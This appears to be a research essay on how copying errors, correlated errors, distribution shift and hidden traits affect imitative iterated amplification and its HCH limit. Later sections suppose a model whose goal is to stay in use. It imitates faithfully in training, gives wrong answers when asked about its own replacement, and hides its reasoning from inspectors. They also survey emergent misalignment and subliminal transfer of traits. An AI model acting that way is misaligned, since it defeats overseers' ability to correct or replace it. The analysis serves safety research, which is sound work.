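| 2 | 13 | 1.3% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 4 | 121 | 11% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 6 | 1,093 | 66% | 1 in 109,000 |
| 8 | 9,841 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 980,000 |

Errors in this tree still reach the model, even though nobody runs the tree. M1 copies a few answers incorrectly, M2 learns from a human who consulted M1, and so on up to M7.

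The bound doesn't include the number of training rounds, so errors don't have to accumulate from round to round. On a question of depth 6, M100 has the same bound as M7, because in every round humans answer the smallest questions alone and the model learns from them again. Questions that lead back to themselves don't reduce to these smallest questions, but if amplification is a contraction with factor γ, the error still settles at no more than ε ÷ (1 − γ).

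Depth alone does not determine the error either. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions whether the human halves the list or removes one number at a time. So with ε = 0.1%, both methods fail about 64% of the time, although halving takes far fewer rounds of training.

Developers who see only a training loss know less than these examples assume. When a model assigns probabilities to answers, the usual loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human's. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. To guarantee an ε of 0.1%, the loss must come within two millionths of a nat (a unit of information) of its minimum. Coming within 0.02 nats guarantees only an ε of 10%. Developers also don't know the exact minimum, because people vary in what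 they write.

### Errors that a human catches

A wrong subtotal almost always produces a wrong total. In other tasks, the human may notice that a reply is wrong, or the reply may not affect her answer. For example, someone forecasting a town's demand for water would probably question an estimate of a million litres a day per household.

Let s be the chance that one wrong reply spoils the answer above it. The bound becomes

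e(k) ≤ ε + b × s × e(k − 1)

If a human asks three subquestions and a wrong reply makes her answer wrong 30% of the time, the error rate at each level is at most 90% of the rate at the level below, plus 0.1 percentage points. The error rate is then at most 0.52% at depth 6 and stays below 1% at any depth.

The result changes when s exceeds one in three. When s is 40%, the bound is only 1.3% at depth 6 but 22% at depth 20. A human who asks ten subquestions has to catch more than 90% of the wrong replies to stay below the corresponding threshold.

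How often she can do this depends on the task. If she asks for the factors of a large number, she can check the reply by multiplying them. But a wrong reply about whether a new alloy will crack after thirty years may look exactly like a right one.

### Three answers to each subquestion

She can also ask for several answers and take the majority answer. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes combining agents that are right 80% of the time into a group that is right as often as we like. If the agents' errors are independent, the majority answer is right 89.6% of the time with three agents and 98.8% of the time with eleven.

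Suppose the human puts each subquestion to the model three times. If each reply is wrong with an independent chance of e, the vote fails only when at least two are wrong, which has a chance of 3e² − 2e³. For e = 0.1%, that is about three in a million. The bound for three subquestions becomes

e(k) ≤ ε + 3 × (3e(k − 1)² − 2e(k − 1)³)

With voting and ε = 0.1%, the error bound never rises above about 0.101%. Almost all of that is the error in copying the final answer, which is not voted on. Voting keeps the error low at every depth if ε is below a threshold of about 2.9%, but at ε = 5% the bound passes 70% by depth 6.

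Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) show how much this can achieve in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the goal is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system used a separate language model call for each move and completed over a million moves without an error. For each move, it kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes. It also discarded badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

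If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

A model that is right 99% of the time would normally fail after about a hundred moves. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the model has roughly a one in three chance of finishing a million moves without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and requires slightly more than four answers per move.

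According to Meyerson and colleagues, this depends on a correct answer being likely and no wrong answer being more likely. They made each step tiny to meet this condition, and they assumed that someone had already worked out the steps. Imitative amplification makes the condition harder to meet. When a human consults M6, the model answers a large subquestion in a single step, because distillation has compressed all the smaller steps involved.

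### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano worked on this problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. The AI safety organization CeSIA illustrates it with a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a process relies on ten of the model's decisions and any failure ruins the result, the process fails 9.6% of the time.

The recurrence above counts every answer that differs from HCH's, but Christiano was concerned with agents that stop trying to help. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The task is to combine copies of him into a group that wants this on only one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible, because a large group of sufficiently corrigible agents is very unlikely to have more than one bad member.

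In his proposed procedure, three agents discuss the problem and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random from the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being bad. About 3% of groups of three contain exactly one bad agent, and about 0.03% contain two or more. If a group with one bad agent chose among the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The discussion helps only if the good agents can tell a bad proposal from a good one. If they reduce the bad proposal's chance of being chosen from one in three to one in thirty, the failure rate falls to about 0.13%.

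Christiano saw several obstacles that don't arise when agents take a majority vote on a sum. The eight numbers have one correct total, but a task such as planning a city's flood defences may have many good answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and agents with different good answers can't agree, their votes won't identify the bad one. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others may also persuade them. And the time agents spend criticizing each other's proposals leaves them less for the task itself.

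So reliability amplification gives up some ability to reduce failures, while ordinary amplification adds ability but makes failures more common. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification makes failures four times as common, and a round of reliability amplification halves them. Cancelling the failures added by one ordinary round then takes two reliability rounds, so the scheme makes progress only if the ordinary round gains more ability than the two reliability rounds lose. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain. He thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a strong aligned agent from weak ones.

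### When every copy makes the same mistake

Two very different models can both have an average error of 0.1%. One has a 0.1% chance of answering wrongly each time it is asked any question. The other always answers 99.9% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer removes nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the second's. Developers who test each question only once can't tell which kind of model they have.

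*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives a human example. Kim almost never steals for fun, and the thefts become rarer still if most of several copies of Kim must agree to them. But Kim always steals when Kim's crush suggests it, so if every copy hears that suggestion, they all agree.

Real models probably fall in between. Suppose half of the wrong replies are mistakes all three copies share. Voting then removes most of the other half, but a human with three subquestions still passes on 1.5 times the error from the level below. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is about 3.4% at depth 6 and keeps growing. With three subquestions, the error stays low at any depth only if fewer than a third of the errors are shared.

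Asking many more times doesn't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when voters share influences such as training data, the failure rate of an ever larger vote approaches the chance that those influences leave each voter less than 50% likely to be right. It also gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose vote shares would vary as little as those of n correlated ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

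Here γ is the correlation between voters, not the contraction factor. With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. If the correlation comes only from shared noise that never pushes the voters' accuracy below 50%, a large enough vote still reaches the truth, but it needs more voters than if they were independent.

Voting lowers accuracy when a model gives the right answer less than half the time. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and a majority of 63 only about 5%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small language models on most of the hard science problems in its test. Neither of two warning signs that take little compute, agreement among the samples and the model's uncertainty about each word, could identify the problems where voting would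 hurt.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often a model's wrong answers to the same problem match. Two sizes of the Qwen3 language model answered every problem eight times with step-by-step reasoning on and eight times with it off. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, two wrong answers matched about 60% of the time without reasoning and about 76% with it. Random choice among the nine wrong options would produce a match 11% of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition where the model has to produce its own answer, the rates were much lower, at 10% to 14% without reasoning and 19% to 26% with it.

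Reasoning increased the matching in all ten comparisons, but it also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of about 2.7. Althoubi found that the increased matching and the drop in errors roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little.

These rates cover only pairs in which both answers are wrong, so they don't give the share of errors that remain after voting. They do indicate what the human would see in those cases. If the two wrong answers differ, she knows that something needs checking, but if they match, the vote appears to confirm the mistake.

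Developers could train several different models instead of consulting one model repeatedly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't be used to tell which one.

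*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than the human work they replace. HCH's outputs are correlated too, because it consists of copies of one person. If Hugh has a mistaken belief about chemistry, every Hugh in the tree has it, and a vote among them won't correct it. Copying this mistake doesn't make a model a worse approximation of HCH, but errors that training adds to Hugh's own do.

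Voting can still be very useful when a model's mistakes are mostly slips. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this to errors that were closer to independent than to perfectly shared. This is compatible with the results on hard science, because voting over more samples corrects occasional slips but not a misconception that the samples repeat.

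Getting three answers per subquestion also takes more work. A human with three subquestions needs nine replies instead of three, and comparing long replies takes time. Distillation keeps this increase from multiplying at every level. Without it, asking every subquestion three times would expand the 1,093-person tree to 597,871 people. Three separately trained models would share fewer mistakes, but developers would have to pay to train all three.

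### A model too small for its target

More training reduces some copying errors. Others remain because the model is too small to compute the human's answer, however many examples it sees.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, separate the two. They trained small language models (students) to predict the outputs of others (teachers), with sizes from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Their formula for a student's loss has this form:

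student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ)ᶜ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the amount of text it trains on. The other letters inside the brackets are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results, and this b is unrelated to the number of subquestions. The factor g depends on how well the teacher predicts text and how well the student could have learned without the teacher. With unlimited training, the term containing D disappears but the term containing N remains, and only a larger student can reduce it.

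In imitative amplification, ε may therefore have a floor. Suppose a model's size prevents its copying error from falling below 0.05%. Even after unlimited training, it would fail 42% of the time in the tree with three subquestions and a depth of 6, if errors were independent and always fatal.

The floor may also rise from round to round. If developers keep the model the same size, each new model has to compress the work of a human and several copies of its predecessor, and the amount of work to compress grows as the predecessor improves.

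Christiano considered this a serious problem, according to a 2020 comment from Wei Dai to Hubinger. Dai was drawing on an email conversation from the previous September that had also included William Saunders. He wrote that Christiano thought imitative amplification would run into trouble once the overseer had grown beyond the capacity of the model class, the set of models that the chosen network could represent. Getting as close as possible to HCH would then give poor results unless developers had a more sophisticated notion of "close". Dai gave this as part of the reason Christiano and Ought had moved to approval-based amplification, which trains a model to give the answers that the assisted human rates most highly.

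The closest available answer can be a bad one. Suppose an overseer writes reports for a water company, each with twenty routine sentences and one chemical dose that took a long calculation. A model that can't do the calculation gets its lowest loss by copying the routine sentences and guessing the dose. Saying that it didn't know would be more useful, but the overseer always knows the dose, so her reports contain no admissions of ignorance for the model to copy. A report with a guessed dose is still an excellent imitation when measured by the words it gets right. Yudkowsky saw this weakness in judging nearness by the distance between outputs.

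Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify her teaching, as an adult does for a child. She might gradually make the material harder and go back if the model stopped learning well. She could then look for another way to improve the model's performance and see whether the model could learn it. Dai wrote that he received no reply on this point.

His proposal would change both what the overseer teaches and which HCH the model approximates. Suppose a model can learn to add at most eight numbers. If the overseer keeps teaching longer sums, the model learns to guess. If she writes "too long" for every list of more than eight, the model can copy her perfectly, and training approaches the HCH of a human who refuses long lists. That HCH is weaker than one whose human adds long lists, but the model would approximate it more accurately. Deciding where to stop is easy for addition, but an overseer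 who gives strategic advice may not know which of her ideas the model has understood.

### Strong teachers and small students

Recent measurements support Christiano's worry that a teacher can become too strong. Busbridge and colleagues found a "capacity gap," in which improving the teacher helps the student at first but eventually makes it worse. In every case, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student increased as the teacher became more capable.

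That second result bears more directly on approximation. The student's loss in the formula measures how well it predicts ordinary text, and some students did this better than their teachers. The divergence measures how closely the student matches its teacher, which is what imitative amplification relies on. A student may therefore predict text well while moving further from its teacher.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on worked solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used solutions with either long, reflective reasoning or short reasoning. The other used solutions from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for five of the students, all Qwen2.5 models.

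| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer, including two Llama models, learned more from short reasoning, while the five larger ones learned more from long reasoning. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, since only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, one of them by less than a point.

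Knowledge of the subject mattered too. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap between long and short reasoning than a general model of the same size. Busbridge and colleagues likewise conclude that the capacity gap depends on how well the student and teacher can learn, which their relative size only partly determines. So an overseer can't tell from parameter count alone what a model will be able to copy.

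Li and colleagues also tried something close to Dai's proposal, which they call Mix Distillation. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on one long solution for every four short ones. It scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 when trained on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, about six points better than either teacher alone. So the student benefited from harder solutions when they were mixed with easier ones.

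These tests measured mathematical ability, not how often the student gave the same answer as its teacher. The students also saw the reasoning behind each answer, which a model in imitative amplification does not. An overseer could include some of that reasoning in her answers to simplify her teaching, but the model would then have to learn to write it too.

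## Errors on questions that training did not cover

Every error rate so far has been an average over the training questions. A question that never appears in training has no effect on that average, however badly the model answers it. The model can therefore still get such questions wrong after the training loss has reached zero, and amplification keeps producing new ones.

### Two models with the same perfect score

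Suppose developers train two models to add, using every list of up to eight numbers. Model A learns to add lists of any length. Model B adds lists of up to eight numbers correctly but answers 0 for any longer list. Both have zero training loss, and on every training question each gives the same answer as a human who consults it, but only A resembles HCH.

We can't use the fixed-point argument to distinguish the two models, because it assumes a model that agrees with Amp(M) on every question, and training has checked this only for lists of up to eight numbers. A human consulting B could sum sixteen numbers by asking for two sums of eight, and her total would differ from B's answer of 0. But nobody asked her to do this during training, so the difference never affected the loss. With thirty-two numbers, even asking her wouldn't reveal B's error, because she would ask B for two sums of sixteen,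 get 0 twice and answer 0, as B does.

If training leaves out just 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10³⁰ ways to answer them, and a model can get the same perfect training score with any of them. The model that training produces depends on the network's design and the training method.

Gaps in the training set can also make M's answers wrong on questions that training did cover. Suppose the developers train on lists of eight but never on lists of four, and M happens to answer 14 instead of 15 for the first half of our list. The human adds 14 and 21 and writes 35. M learns to answer 35 and gets a perfect score on the full list, although HCH's answer is 36. A perfect score guarantees agreement with HCH only if every chain of subquestions ends and the training set includes every subquestion in those chains. Even then, the guarantee covers only the questions in the training set.

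### New questions in every round

Developers can't list all the subquestions in advance, because the human chooses them after reading the model's replies. Suppose an engineer at a water company asks which pump is most likely to fail. The initial model, M0, returns gibberish, so she asks nothing further. By the fifth round of training, the model might reply that pump 12 is running hot, and she might then ask how hot its bearings can safely get. The model has never trained on that question, because no earlier reply led anyone to ask it.

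Mistakes also lead to new questions. In the card-shuffling task, a wrong reply makes H ask about a position that the card never reached. HCH would not ask that question, so even a complete record of HCH's subquestions would not include it.

Each round of training changes the model's replies, and the new replies can lead the human to ask subquestions that the previous round didn't cover. If the replies eventually stop changing, the subquestions do too, since the human asks the same things after reading the same replies. People who use the finished model also ask their own questions.

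### One question in a million

Suppose the company has to adjust its chlorine dose when the water is very cold. One training question in a million depends on this adjustment, and the model always gets it wrong. These mistakes add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the model's average error in training. In winter, though, 5% of the company's requests might depend on the adjustment, and the model would get all of them wrong.

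More generally, if no question is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error rate in use is at most C times the training error. Here C is 50,000 and the training error is one in a million, so the bound is 5%. If training omitted a question that comes up in use, no value of C is large enough, and the bound does not limit the error rate.

Training can include the winter requests without revealing the problem. A human working out a dose gets the wrong adjustment from the model and writes the wrong dose. The next model copies her dose exactly, so it incurs no loss on it. The error increases the loss only on the adjustment itself.

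Random testing would rarely find the error. Someone who tests 10,000 questions drawn from the training distribution has a 1% chance of including this one, and would need about three million questions for a 95% chance. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers wouldn't help, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Developers could give more weight to subquestions that many tasks rely on, but they would have to know which tasks people will give the model.

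### Training on the learner's own situations

Researchers who train machines to copy an expert's actions face a similar difficulty. A learner that has watched only good driving, for example, has never seen how to get back onto the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much this can worsen performance and gives a method for reducing the effect.

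Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert visits. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil at most T steps. If J is the total cost of the task and no step costs more than 1, then

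J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the extra cost could be as high as 10, whereas mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add only 0.1 on average. For some tasks the cost does grow with the square of T, so a better proof couldn't remove the problem.

The method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), starts by training the learner on the expert's own runs. The learner then performs the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the earlier ones and train again. After enough repetitions, at least one of the learners satisfies

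J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

The term ε is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner can achieve on all the collected situations. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The number of repetitions needed grows roughly as u × T.

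Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, a learner trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. The learner trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free, because its training data included positions from its own runs in which Mario was stuck.

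Amplification can use the same idea, with the question that the model receives in place of the situation and the assisted human in place of the expert. Developers would record the subquestions that people put to the current model, ask assisted humans to answer them, and add the results to the training set. The training set would then cover the question about hot bearings soon after it first came up, as well as questions that arise from the model's own mistakes.

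But the bound doesn't carry over directly. The expert in DAgger gives the same quality of advice throughout, whereas Amp(M) changes as M improves, so an answer from the third round may be out of date by the ninth. The proof also needs a learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this from a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural networks generally don't meet. The guarantee also concerns average loss in the situations the learner meets during training, so it gives little assurance about the chlorine adjustment if training takes place in summer.

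### Errors from a different aim

The errors described so far occur because the model fails to predict HCH's answer. A model could also predict that answer correctly and give a different one because it has another objective. Preventing this is the problem of inner alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on, not just score well on it during training.

Suppose the developers discover the fault in the winter doses and add 1,000 examples of the adjustment. A model that was only incompetent learns the rule, and its winter doses improve. But suppose instead that the model's goal is to stay in use at the company, and that it copies HCH during training because a good score serves that goal. It already answers all 1,000 examples correctly, so they change nothing. It departs from HCH only when a wrong answer would serve its goal, for example when the company asks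 whether to replace it. If it can distinguish real decisions from training exercises, more exercises won't expose it.

In an intermediate case, a model might have learned to write whatever an engineer would find familiar. Its answers would match HCH's on routine questions and fail on unusual ones. More varied questions would reveal the difference and could correct it, because the model isn't hiding anything.

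Yudkowsky's warning about errors that something clever has chosen applies to a model with a different aim. Such a model can also coordinate its errors, so the previous section's probability calculations, which treat errors as accidents, don't apply to it.

### What training passes on besides the answers

Experiments show that training a language model on a narrow set of questions can change its behaviour far outside that set. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one harmful habit becomes harmful more generally. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned only to write insecure code and then endorsed AI dominance and extremist politics. Other researchers got similar results by training on bad medical and risky financial advice. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026),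 the effect appears in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

Askin and colleagues trained models on misaligned answers from one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring, then tested them on the others. Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks in the same subject. Training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one combination reduced its misalignment to nearly zero on all of them.

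The loss does not determine how a model behaves on subjects that training did not cover, but training may still favour one outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) varied the training schedule in one such experiment to look for solutions that fitted the data equally well without the broad misalignment, but they found no strong examples.

These experiments resemble amplification only loosely, because the training answers were bad. In amplification, a careful human writes the answers, so emergent misalignment would be a danger mainly if she consistently made one kind of harmful mistake.

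Subliminal learning comes closer, because the training data look harmless. In the usual design, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student often names the cat as its favourite animal. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same network. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports a small image-recognition experiment in which a student trained on its teacher's outputs for pure noise could learn to classify handwritten digits, provided the two had the same starting weights.

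Researchers disagree about how fragile this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of training that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

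*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this result by tuning the learning rate separately for each size of addition. The smallest additions then transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But more distinct examples strengthened the effect, and training all the weights required orders of magnitude more of them to produce it. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also reports that a hidden trait became easier to detect in the student as the data grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples. Amplification would generate a great deal of data, so training all the weights may not prevent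 the transfer.

More complicated traits can also pass to the student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in the best setup. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student did this for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. It had learned part of a rule about inputs absent from its training data. To get this result, the researchers had to train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word).

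Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used the design closest to amplification. They made one version of a language model more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train smaller students built on different base models. They then gave the students management scenarios and counted how often each avoided an action that risked harming someone.

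| How the student learned | Qwen2.5-7B: harm-avoiding / harm-accepting teacher | Granite-4.1-8B: harm-avoiding / harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's full answers | 58.7% / 31.0% | 51.5% / 28.1% |
| From the same answers, ignoring the 2% or so of tokens where the two teachers would differ | 51.3% / 31.7% | 46.3% / 36.8% |
| From its own answers, with the teacher only scoring them | 35.8% / 28.4% | 42.5% / 33.4% |

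The two Granite students in the first row scored 64.2% and 64.1% on new science questions, so testing them only on the subject they had trained on would have shown almost no difference between them. They are not quite the two perfect models described earlier, since each learned from differently worded answers, but they show how little we can learn from scores on the training subject alone.

A second family of teachers produced smaller differences, and almost none in one student. The students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The difference in harm avoidance remained when another language model paraphrased the answers, though its size varied.

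In the last row, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher judges them, much as in DAgger. Askin and colleagues tested this method and others with misaligned teachers, and found that it transferred misalignment more strongly than ordinary training on the teacher's answers. So collecting data from the learner's own situations fixes the problem of situations that the teacher's examples didn't cover, but it doesn't prevent the student from learning the teacher's misalignment.

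In amplification, unlike in all these experiments, a human writes the answers or at least combines the replies. This should weaken any hidden signal if she uses her own words. The signal would weaken less if she pasted in the model's replies, or if a second model took her place, as in Christiano and colleagues' version. Developers would probably also start each new model from the previous one's weights, and subliminal learning is strongest under that condition.

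Transfer of this kind could support Christiano's induction as well as threaten it. An honest and corrigible Mn may pass on some of that disposition to its successor along with the answers. But if Mn has another aim, its successor may inherit part of it even when every answer in the training set is correct. Developers therefore need to check both the answers and the model that helped to produce them.

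### Enlarging the training set and inspecting the model

Developers can collect subquestions as they arise, invent unusual ones and have red teams look for failures. This steadily reduces errors caused by incompetence, but it can't cover every possible question and works poorly against a model that recognizes tests.

In Hubinger's inspections between rounds, the overseer is at least as strong as any target the model learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than its target if it finds a more compact way to do the same work, which it must do for the method to run on a practical amount of compute. Even an overseer stronger than the model could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. The inspections also have to be frequent, because once a model becomes deceptive, it may start to disguise its reasoning.

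Hubinger instead proposes using the overseer's judgment throughout training. The model is then trained both to match the assisted human's answers and to lower the probability she assigns to it causing a catastrophe. Because she can consider situations that no training question describes, this covers more than imitation alone. It might also steer the model away from deception before it begins. But the model might learn to look safe to her without being safe, perhaps by making its workings harder to read. Hubinger also has to assume that some perfect imitator of HCH could convince her that it was harmless, since otherwise the two goals would conflict even in the limit.

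Tang and Yen's results are a reason to be cautious about correcting a model by judging its answers. Tang and Yen trained some students further on pairs of better and worse responses. The students became more inclined to avoid harm, but those with a harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than those with an unmodified teacher, by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for Granite. Hubinger's overseer would also look inside the model, which was not part of this training.

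Deception may be hard to detect directly, so Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property that rules it out and that his 2021 plan also relies on. A myopic model aims only to match a standard such as HCH's answer, without considering what its answer will cause. A non-myopic model might give simpler and less useful replies to make the human who reads them easier to predict, which would improve its own score later. A myopic model has no reason to do this, or to behave well during training in order to gain influence afterward.

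The check has to examine how the model chooses its answers, because both kinds of model can give identical answers throughout training. This requires tools for reading a network's reasoning, and the result depends on how good those tools are. Even a myopic model may aim for HCH's answer about the chlorine adjustment and get it wrong.

### Asking the human when the models disagree

A model could also refer questions it is unsure about to the person it imitates (the demonstrator). *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this and proves bounds on its behaviour. The imitator weights many possible models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted her so far, and keeps those with enough weight. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these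 probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will open a valve with probability 90% and leave it shut with probability 10%, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator opens the valve with probability 60%, leaves it shut with probability 10%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time.

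This protects against both kinds of error. A model with another aim may be among those the imitator considers if it has predicted perfectly so far. But as long as a correct model is also among them, the two disagree when the bad model first departs from the demonstrator, and the imitator can't take an action that the correct model rules out. The rule resembles Christiano's earlier idea of using a million predictors.

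Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the imitator asking the demonstrator falls towards zero over time. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the correct model always remains among those the imitator treats as plausible. The event can still become much more likely, because the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator.

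In their example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator considers 531,441 possible models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked her an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The proven limits are far looser. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem bounds the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities by about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice.

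The proofs assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. Someone also has to choose how much weight a model needs before the imitator takes it into account, and a good choice depends on the correct model's initial weight. Developers might approximate the method by training several neural networks and having the system ask the human when their outputs differ. But if the networks all made the same mistake about the chlorine adjustment, their outputs would match and the system would not ask.

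With amplification, one handover can lead to others, because the person who answers is an assisted human who puts subquestions to the model. Suppose she asks three, and the model hands over 4% of the questions it receives, about the same share as in the restaurant example. Each handover then leads directly to 0.12 more on average, which makes about 1.14 in total, counting the original and all that follow from it. If the model hands over more than a third of its questions, each handover leads directly to more than one other on average, and the number of people needed keeps growing until the subquestions are small enough for a person to answer without the model. On a wholly unfamiliar subject, real people would have to carry out much of the HCH tree.

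## Forms of amplification that do not aim at HCH

To show that imitative amplification has HCH as its limit, Hubinger replaces the model at every level with a human who consults a model. This works because a perfectly trained model gives the answer that the human would write. The result is a branching tree because the human can ask several subquestions. If developers change what training rewards or what the human may ask, the limit changes too, and for several well-known methods nobody knows what it is.

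### One question each, or none

A reader asked Rohin Shah whether every amplification procedure resembles an HCH tree that deepens with each round. Shah said no and gave two counterexamples. If the human can ask only one assistant one question, the humans form a chain instead of a tree. If amplification gives the human more and more facts but no assistants, the result looks nothing like HCH.

A chain can add our eight numbers. If each human asks for the sum of all but the last number, this takes seven humans, the same number as the tree. The chain does worse on harder questions. A tree of depth 10 in which each human asks three subquestions contains 88,573 humans, while a chain of the same depth contains 11. A human in the chain who has to compare two engineering proposals must give both to the same assistant, who has no more time than she does.

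If the human is given facts but no assistants, the model learns to answer as a well-briefed human would. Nobody consults anyone else, so the limit is a single person who has read as much of the briefing as she had time for.

### Training for approval

Approval-based amplification keeps the subquestions but changes the training signal. A human who consults the current model rates a proposed answer, and training pushes the next model towards highly rated answers. Suppose M0 returns noise and each later model always finds the answer with the highest rating:

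1. M1 gives the answer that a human working alone would rate most highly.
2. M2 gives the answer that a human consulting M1 would rate most highly.
3. M3 gives the answer that a human consulting M2 would rate most highly.

Let r(Q, X, M) be the rating that a human consulting M gives to answer X for question Q. The two training rules are then:

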